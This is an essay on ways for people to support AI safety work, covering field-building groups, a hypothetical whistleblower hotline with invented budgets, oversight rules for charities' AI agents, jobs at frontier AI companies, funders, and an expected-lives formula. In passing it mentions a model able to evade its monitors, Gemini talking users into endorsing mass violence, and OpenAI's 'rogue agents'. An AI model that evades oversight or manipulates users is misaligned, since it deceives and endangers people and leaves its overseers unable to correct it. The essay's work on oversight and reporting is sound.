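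Akshyae Singh co-founded The Frame, which trains video creators to explain AI safety on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. One of its fellows, Michaël Trazzi, organised the Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco, though he might have done so without the fellowship.

Kairos supports AI safety groups at universities, and until spring 2026 it did this with only three employees. A small team can reach many students because volunteers run the groups. Zurek credits Kairos with getting more of these volunteers to consider careers in building the field, though most still want to become researchers.

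The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), founded in Berlin, helps people inside AI companies who want to report dangers. It has also campaigned for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, welcomed Anthropic's decision to publish its policy. The Information reports that OpenAI later took similar steps. AIWI may have influenced both companies, but so may the legal protections for AI whistleblowers that California and the European Union were introducing. OpenAI may also have been responding to a 2024 scandal over agreements that stopped departing staff from criticising it.

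### A support service for whistleblowers

Employees often learn about a danger long before anyone outside the company. But many whistleblower laws protect only people who report illegal conduct. According to AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026), only a few American states also cover reports of a "substantial and specific danger to public health and safety". An engineer who finds that a new model can evade its monitors might have no protection if no law required the monitors to work. She might also fear losing her company shares, which can make up much of her pay and which the laws don't explicitly protect.

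Newer laws fill part of this gap. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that both California and the EU have whistleblower protections for staff at frontier developers. California's law applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 calculations. The EU opened an online tool for anonymous reports in November 2025, but Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* notes that protection against retaliation was due to cover reports about the EU's AI Act only from August 2026. Employees may well need a lawyer to work out which rules apply to them.

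Company policies are a weaker safeguard, because they often give staff no rights that a court would enforce. AIWI cites research finding that people who first raised concerns internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under American federal whistleblower laws. That could simply be because most whistleblowers raise concerns internally first, so the figure doesn't prove that doing so is riskier.

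Imagine a founder who has run an employment advice line in London for ten years and wants to help staff at AI companies. She first asks AIWI and a dozen employment lawyers what help they can't provide. If they say that callers already get good advice quickly, she should offer to help AIWI rather than start her own service. In this invented case, they tell her that callers wait three weeks for a lawyer who understands both employment law and trade secrets, so she plans a service that offers a confidential call within two days.

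She tests it for six months before setting up a permanent organisation.

| Cost of the six-month test (invented) | Amount |
|---|---|
| Part-time coordinator | £30,000 |
| 200 hours of specialist legal advice at £250 an hour | £50,000 |
| Secure communications and an independent security check | £15,000 |
| Insurance | £5,000 |
| Telling employees that the service exists | £10,000 |
| Total | £110,000 |

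The service depends on employees calling before they resign or leak documents, lawyers answering quickly, and a board member or regulator looking into what the employees report. The founder can pay the lawyers but can only encourage the others. Before she opens, she should find out who at each regulator will receive a report and what they have the power to do. Otherwise she may help employees take a serious personal risk to inform someone who can't act.

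Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, suggest that official programmes work better when they pay rewards, protect whistleblowers and accept anonymous reports. Their cases span 15 industries and the years 1978 to 2020. The founder can offer anonymous first calls and legal advice, but only a government could run a large reward scheme. Because the study covers people who came forward, it doesn't directly show what kept others quiet.

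If the test goes well, she opens a full service that costs £400,000 a year. The table shows what she might hope for.

| Step | Invented number in a year | How she could check |
|---|---|---|
| Employees call | 40 | Count first calls without storing names |
| The concern is a serious danger, not an ordinary workplace dispute | 20 | A lawyer classifies each call |
| The employee reports it | 8 | The employee confirms it |
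| The report contains something new to the recipient | 3 | The recipient confirms it, if the employee agrees |
| The company or regulator changes something | 1 | A public record or written confirmation |

Calls are easy to count, but the last two rows are much better evidence that the service works. Even then, if there is a 50% chance that the change would have happened without the service, the service produces an average of one additional change every two years, at a cost of £800,000. That change might be a repaired monitor or a delayed release. Most of these changes would do nothing to prevent extinction, and nobody can say in advance which one would. Funders are paying for a small chance that an employee notices something terrible and tells the right person in time.

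The founder should decide when to stop before she becomes attached to the organisation. She could close after the test if fewer than five people have called about a serious danger, or if AIWI starts offering the same advice. She should stop taking calls at once if she can't keep callers' identities secret, since a leak could end their careers.

It is harder to decide whether to close a service because none of its reports has yet led to a change. If useful changes happen at random and average one a year, a service that works has about a 37% chance of seeing none in its first year and a 14% chance of seeing none in its first two. One year without a change is therefore weak evidence that the service is failing, as long as employees are calling and recipients say they are learning something. After two such years, it is reasonable to ask an outsider whether to continue.

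### Changing an existing charity or company

Most social innovators will not change career or found an AI organisation, but many already run organisations that use AI. In *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), the law firm Debevoise expects more staff complaints about AI as companies adopt agents and the public grows more sceptical. It advises companies to consider strengthening their oversight of AI and making sure they can back up their claims about it. Debevoise sells this kind of advice, but it is sensible for charities too. A charity that tells donors its AI has doubled the number of people it places in work should be able to show how it counted them.

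An employment charity could adopt a one-page set of rules for its AI agents:

- Each agent has its own login and can open only the files it needs.
- A named member of staff approves any payment, any deletion and any message that could cost a client a job or benefit.
- The charity keeps records of what the agent did in a place that the agent can't edit.
- Any member of staff can switch the agent off without asking permission.
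- Once every three months, the team does the agent's work without it for a day.

The last rule slows work for a day but lets the director see whether the charity could manage if she had to replace the agent. Staff will soon ignore the approval rule if they have to approve 500 messages a day, so it should cover only decisions that could do real harm.

The reason for a director to adopt these rules is to protect her clients. The rules have almost no effect on existential risk, because a charity's agent doesn't control a power grid and frontier developers won't change how they train their models in response. They might help indirectly if a larger organisation copied them or a regulator wanted a working example.

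Charities can have slightly wider influence through their purchasing conditions. A charity could ask its supplier to report security incidents within three days, show evidence of outside testing and let the charity take its data elsewhere. Many suppliers build their products on another company's model, so they may know little about how that model was tested. A national health service or a large group of housing associations is more likely to get answers than a single charity, so a small charity may do the most good by persuading such a body to ask.

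Joint statements work best when they ask a particular person to make a specific decision. A minister can welcome a letter from 200 charities calling for "responsible AI" and do nothing. If the same charities ask her to require independent tests before companies release frontier models, she has to agree, refuse or visibly avoid the question. Organisations that work with refugees, patients or schoolchildren can also explain how AI failures would affect the people they serve. They should leave claims about the chance of extinction to people who can defend them.

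### How well-meant work can do harm

New groups often duplicate existing ones. If three charities each spend £50,000 on an introductory course for teachers, the field gets three similar courses and may still have nobody to advise whistleblowers. A founder can make duplication less likely by showing her plan to existing groups before she raises money. Their objections aren't necessarily decisive, because an established group may also dislike competition.

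Teachers and film-makers can both spread errors widely, but errors in a film are harder to correct. A teacher who wrongly tells 30 pupils that scientists have measured a 10% chance of extinction can correct herself the next day, whereas a film-maker who tells a million viewers the same thing will never reach most of them again. Paying two researchers, one who believes in the risk and one who doubts it, to check the script would cost very little.

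Organisers can make the issue partisan without meaning to, for example by recruiting only from one party's networks. This brings in the first supporters quickly, but legislators from the other party may start to see the issue as their opponents' cause. A group that wants a law to survive a change of government should involve respected people from both parties from the start, even if this means leaving out demands that many of its members support.

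Some work meant to slow the race to build more powerful AI may speed it up. A dramatic film about what AI can do may attract investors to the industry as well as worry voters, and a course on AI risk may inspire a talented student to join a frontier developer. Course organisers should therefore find out what jobs their former students take and count moves into building more powerful AI as a possible harm.

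### The dispute over working for AI companies

AI companies also hire people without technical training, and increasingly want people who can sell. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that openings for people who bring products to customers were increasing quickly.

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) advises against most jobs at frontier AI companies, including those in marketing, communications, sales, human resources and operations. It makes an exception for people who trust the company's leaders and structures enough to feel very good about helping it succeed. The charity argues that most employees speed up the development of powerful AI, whatever they think about safety, because they help the company earn money and attract investment.

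A common reply is that someone else would take the job anyway. If one salesperson would bring in £2 million a year and the next candidate £1.8 million, the first adds only £200,000 a year by accepting. But the company presumably offered her the job because it thought she would do it better. 80,000 Hours adds that high pay and fast hiring suggest these companies are short of good people, in which case her effect would be larger. The organisation also thinks it is wrong for people to do work they believe is harmful just because someone else would do it.

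The better argument for joining is that a careful leading company might make everyone safer. 80,000 Hours cites the safety policy Anthropic published in 2023, which seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones. On this view, somebody who sells Anthropic's products helps it keep the position that gives it influence. The charity last substantially updated this advice in August 2024, and events since then support both sides. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but also halted some riskier training in 2026.

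80,000 Hours lists some jobs at these companies. It disagrees with people who think it is never acceptable to speed up AI while nobody knows how to make it safe. It also discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is worth checking its reasoning with people who have no such connection.

The details of the job matter too. 80,000 Hours guesses that an operations manager who helps a safety team work with the rest of the company often does some good. But it has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to try for other roles. A new employee in sales is unlikely to see the secret test results that would make her a useful whistleblower, so hoping to become one is a poor reason to take such a job.

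Leaving can be harder than joining, because pay packages often reward people for staying and colleagues who believe in the company may gradually change a newcomer's mind. Before accepting the job, she could write down what would make her resign, such as the release of a model that had failed the company's own safety tests. She could give the list to a friend outside the industry, ask the friend to go through it with her twice a year, and keep enough savings to live on for six months.

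## Giving money and comparing the ways to help

Someone who can't campaign or change jobs can pay other people to do the work. How much good the money does depends on who else is giving and what they leave unfunded.

### Who funds the work

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder. It gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says the organization committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone.

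Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, tracks 13 funders, including Manifund itself, a website where people fund projects directly. The table shows nine of these funders.

| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Who can give through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Donors of over $250,000 a year |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing | $250M | Nobody; it owns a large stake in OpenAI |
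| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Donors of over $100,000 |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | It doesn't seek donations |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100M | Donors who meet its gift policy |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | No stated policy; it has two main donors |
| Lightcone Commons | Nothing | $45M | Donors who might give $50,000 or more in a round |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Anyone |
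| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M (its predecessor) | $4M | Anyone |

The 13 expected totals for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, more than half of it from Coefficient Giving. The sum counts some money twice, because funders give to each other, and several of the figures are targets or guesses. In June the OpenAI Foundation said it was finalising over $130 million in grants for AI resilience, but by November it hadn't published a list of them. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than Coefficient's own because it includes a second fund.

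Much of the money pays for research. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff observe that donors in this field focus unusually heavily on technical rather than social problems.

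Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five smaller grants, worth just over $1 million together. Three fund better testing of AI models, including $500,000 to FAR.AI for tests of whether models manipulate people. FAR.AI had found that Google's Gemini would talk users into endorsing mass violence, and Google sharply reduced this behaviour after hearing about it. Another $301,600 pays a Berlin group to coordinate about 130 organisations, so that they don't each write their own response whenever a company releases a dangerous model.

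Foundations with other priorities also spend heavily on AI. Ford, MacArthur and others promised $500 million over five years for work on democracy, education, the humanities, labour and security, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025). That is about $100 million a year, a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026.

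### When AI wealth pays for scrutiny of AI

Anthropic listed its shares in late 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Giving 1% of that to AI safety in one year would roughly match Coefficient Giving's expected total for 2026. But many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring, the share price may fall, and some donors will prefer global health or animal welfare.

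TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that the budget for checking AI companies will increasingly rise and fall with those companies' share prices. Suppose a testing group gets $8 million of its $10 million budget from people who own AI shares. If those donors halve their gifts after a crash, the group has $6 million left and must lay off people who know how to examine frontier models. A crash might also slow AI development, but the existing models would still need testing.

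Donations can create a conflict of interest even if no donor asks for a favour. Anthropic's safety policy says that outside bodies reviewing its claims must have no financial interest in the company. But Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, expects that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the kinds of non-profits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer that relies on those gifts has a reason to go easy on the company. Karnofsky also co-founded Coefficient Giving's predecessor and is married to Anthropic's president. Transformer is tied to the same network, because it gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving.

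Groups that want to stop the race are most at risk from this. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing her group funding in order to serve Anthropic's interests. Funders turn groups down for many reasons, so a refusal doesn't prove her claim. But a campaigner with only a few possible funders has little protection if one of them does act out of self-interest.

Some funders have tried to limit their financial ties to AI companies. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a non-profit so they wouldn't profit personally. When Coefficient Giving invests in AI companies, it now passes the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Jaan Tallinn, who pays for much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant-making, lists speed limits on AI and off-switches among his priorities,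 so some money is available to people who want to restrain the industry.

### When a small gift makes a difference

Suppose a donor gives $5,000 to a research group that a large funder already supports, and the large funder then gives the group $4,000 less than it had planned. The group is only $1,000 better off, and the other $4,000 in effect pays for whatever the large funder chooses to support next. According to Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy*, major funders often reduced their grants in this way after a smaller fund had given. Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to donate and recommends where, considers this good for donors who share the large funders' values.

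The large funders may also need skilled people more than money. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its work, and *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* estimates that a new grant-maker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. But in mid-October, about a month after saying it was hiring aggressively, Coefficient listed no open jobs on its careers page. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, an outgoing fund manager doubts that evaluators' lack of time is the biggest problem, and thinks the field has a greater need for people who notice important ideas others have missed.

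A small gift does more good where large funders can't or won't give. They may avoid a group that criticises them, or lack the time to examine a tiny project. EA Funds, which runs several charitable funds, says that whether a pilot goes ahead often depends on a first grant of $25,000. Five donors could provide that amount by giving $5,000 each.

Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new diseases, reasoned that if a cause is about to receive a lot of money, each dollar is worth more before that money arrives. This makes sense for a gift that gets an organisation started, since hiring and planning take months, but much less for one that covers rent a large funder would have paid anyway. A donor can ask a charity what it would do with another $5,000 and whether its biggest funder has already refused to pay for that.

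### Funds open to ordinary donors

At the end of 2026, ordinary donors had few tested places to give. Giving What We Can had relied on two funds for its advice on catastrophic risks, and both are closing. Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund granted a little over $3.5 million from more than 2,000 donors in four years. That total is about 1% of what Coefficient Giving committed in one month. Longview decided it was better at advising major donors. The managers of the other fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, wanted to do other work and had grown tired of the legal complications of unusual grants.

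Giving What We Can says in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) that it approached eight possible replacements, but only one, a nuclear weapons fund, was ready for evaluation that year. Until it finishes more evaluations in early 2027, it will hold most or all of what donors have given to its own catastrophic-risk fund since October. This is cautious, but donors who want their money used now have to give elsewhere.

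The Transformative AI Fund accepts gifts of any size and mostly makes grants below $150,000 to new projects. EA Funds argues that its staff see small projects a lone donor would never hear about, know what usually goes wrong, and can vet and pay out grants more cheaply. It also says that most of its grants will achieve little and that a few big successes have to justify the rest. By 1 November none of the new fund's grants were public, though it had promised a report before the end of the year.

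On Manifund, a donor can choose a project based on its public proposal or give the money to a "regrantor", an individual who decides where to send it. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, evaluators rank the projects, and each funder decides how much to trust each evaluator. When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away.

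All these methods rely on people who know each other. A commenter on the Long-Term Future Fund's closure pointed out that in such a small field, many grants will go to friends and former colleagues of the people who award them. A fund is still probably the better choice for a donor with no contacts in the field. EA Funds concedes that a well-informed donor may sometimes do better alone, and a social innovator who has watched a talented organiser work for ten years may know something that no fund manager does.

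### Comparing a donor, a campaigner and a founder

One way to compare very different ways of helping is to estimate how many lives each saves on average:

Lives saved = N × Δp × s × (1 − c) − L

N is the number of lives at stake. Δp is how much a year of the whole effort lowers the chance of losing them, and s is one person's share of that effort. The term c is the fraction of her contribution that others would have made without her, and L is the good she would have done if she had carried on as before.

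All the inputs below are invented, except that N is 8 billion, roughly everyone alive. Future generations are left out.

The donor gives $5,000 a year to AI safety. Suppose the whole field spends $2 billion a year and lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000, which saves 800,000 lives on average. Her donation is 1/400,000 of the field's spending, so her share is two lives. If half of that benefit would have happened without her donation, she saves one life.

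The campaigner spends five hours a week asking for an audit law. That comes to 250 hours a year, out of the 500,000 that volunteers give the campaign. The campaign lowers the chance of extinction by only 1 in a million, because the law may not pass and may not work. That saves 8,000 lives on average, and her share is four. Halving her share to account for what others would have done without her leaves two.

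The founder runs a charity that cares for mothers and newborn babies, and wants to leave it to start a group that tests AI agents. Suppose all such testing also lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in a million, and she contributes 1/500 of that reduction. Her share is 16 lives, or eight after halving. But her successor at the charity would be less experienced, and five more mothers or babies would die each year, which leaves a net gain of three lives.

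| What changes | Donor | Campaigner | Founder | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2 | 3 | Founder, campaigner, donor |
| The donor's Δp or s is 10 times higher | 10 | 2 | 3 | Donor, founder, campaigner |
| The campaigner's Δp or s is 10 times higher | 1 | 20 | 3 | Campaigner, founder, donor |
| The campaigner's Δp or s is 10 times lower | 1 | 0.2 | 3 | Founder, donor, campaigner |
| The founder's Δp or s is 10 times lower | 1 | 2 | −4.2 | Campaigner, donor, founder |
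| N is 10 times higher for everyone | 10 | 20 | 75 | Founder, campaigner, donor |
| N is 10 times lower for everyone | 0.1 | 0.2 | −4.2 | Campaigner, donor, founder |
| 95% would have happened anyway, for everyone | 0.1 | 0.2 | −4.2 | Campaigner, donor, founder |
| The founder's old charity loses 10 times as much | 1 | 2 | −42 | Campaigner, donor, founder |

Changing one guess at a time produces five of the six possible orders, and each person comes first in some rows and last in others. A factor of ten isn't extreme, since AI researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction differ by more than that.

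The formula also assumes that every dollar or hour does as much good as any other. But the best projects tend to get funded first, so an extra dollar usually does less good than the average one. A campaign for a law either succeeds or fails, so an hour spent on the last undecided legislator may matter more than a thousand hours spent elsewhere.

Of the three, only the founder can end up below zero, because she gives up something that already works. The table assumes that the donor would otherwise have spent the money on herself and that the campaigner would have watched television. The founder should therefore find out how good her successor would be before she spends any time on the probability of extinction, especially since she can answer the question about her successor.

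### Objections to the arithmetic

An obvious objection to the formula is that its inputs are guesses, and multiplying guesses gives an answer that looks more precise than it is. The guesses won't necessarily improve with practice because, as Campos and Schiff point out, some of the dangers lie in the future, so funders get little useful feedback about what works. Defenders reply that somebody who chooses without numbers is still guessing, only less openly. That is true, but the formula, like the step-by-step estimates of extinction risk, is more useful for finding out which guesses matter than for choosing the best option.

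A deeper problem, familiar from Pascal's wager, is that very large stakes can outweigh everything else, even when the probability is tiny. The one life the donor saves is an average. On these figures, her gift has about a 1 in 8 billion chance of preventing extinction, and otherwise it saves nobody. If she also counts Bostrom's 10^16 future lives, the average rises to more than a million lives, which no health charity could match with the same gift.

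Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, accepts a version of this reasoning. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, he told Smith (2026) that the organisation first took up AI safety because it was "a low probability, but a really big outcome". Supporters can also compare the donor to a voter, who almost never decides an election but still has a reason to vote. The comparison works only if the whole effort has a decent chance of succeeding. Votes are known to decide elections, but nobody has shown that $2 billion a year of safety work lowers the risk by 1 in 10,000. It is sensible to give very little weight to a result that depends on a probability with no evidence behind it, however large the result is.

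Work on poverty and disease has more certain results. In August 2026 Coefficient Giving (2026) announced $276 million, shared with the charity evaluator GiveWell, for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where malaria is a leading killer of young children. If nets save one life for every $5,000, a donor who switches from nets to AI safety saves no more expected lives on the starting guesses. If her Δp is ten times too high, each $5,000 she moves saves a tenth of an expected life instead of one.

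People who favour AI safety can answer that the guess might be ten times too low instead, and that large donors already cover much of the health work. In 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its support for GiveWell to $1 billion, and GiveWell lowered its standard for grants from eight times its benchmark to six, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026). The last dollar GiveWell grants may therefore do about a quarter less good than before, but this change is small compared with the uncertainty about AI. One commenter on *$1 billion grant to GiveWell* (2026) suggested that GiveWell's other donors could now give elsewhere. Another objected that GiveWell might spend more than it had planned if those donors stayed. A donor who finds the evidence for nets more convincing need not feel she has missed something.

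Some people reject the whole approach because they think an act can be valuable out of duty or solidarity. The founder may have promised her staff that she would stay until their contract ends, and the formula gives no weight to breaking that promise unless someone dies as a result. A retired nurse may campaign alongside younger nurses because they asked her to, regardless of how much she contributes to the result.

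It works better for a supporter to rule out the options that would breach a duty, and then compare the rest, than to add the harm of broken promises to L. A promise is supposed to bind even when breaking it would do slightly more good. Duty alone rarely settles the choice between two campaigns that both need help, and people have duties to strangers as well as to those they know.

### Choosing without reliable numbers

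Because the ranking of ways to help depends so heavily on guesses, it makes sense to start with small steps that are easy to undo. People can then test whether the work suits them, and after that set a date for deciding whether to continue.

The founder's figures show why it can be worth testing the new work before resigning. Suppose she thinks leaving is equally likely to mean three more lives saved a year or 4.2 fewer. If she resigns at once and stays away for five years, she saves three fewer lives on average. If she first takes three months' leave to try the new work, her charity saves 1.25 fewer lives, but she learns which figure is right. Half the time she goes ahead and saves 15 more lives over five years, and half the time she returns to her old job. After subtracting the 1.25 lives, the average gain is about six. A real trial would tell her less, but it could still be better than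 resigning on a guess.

Her trial should include the hardest part of the real job. She could test one AI agent with a specialist, show the results to a regulator or a company that might use them, and ask what it would do differently. She should also look for money before she resigns. BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety, offers grants of $20,000–200,000 to new organisations and aims to decide in about four weeks. But competition can be severe. A funding round on another platform, grantmaking.ai, supported 33 of 581 applications. While she is away, her deputy can run the charity, which also tests how well the deputy would do as her successor.

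The campaigner risks much less. 80,000 Hours advises people to pick one action and start that week. She could spend ten hours visiting legislators' offices and another ten recruiting volunteers, then ask the campaign's organiser which was more useful. If she dreads both, she could offer to do the campaign's accounts instead. After six months, she can count the meetings she got and the volunteers who stayed, and contact the same legislators again to see whether anything has changed.

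The donor could give $1,000 now to a small project that she has personally questioned and put the other $4,000 in a savings account. She loses some of the benefit of giving early, but by spring 2027 she should be able to read the Transformative AI Fund's first report and Giving What We Can's new evaluations. She should set a deadline for giving the rest and decide in advance where it will go if neither has appeared by then, because otherwise she may still be waiting for better evidence in 2030.
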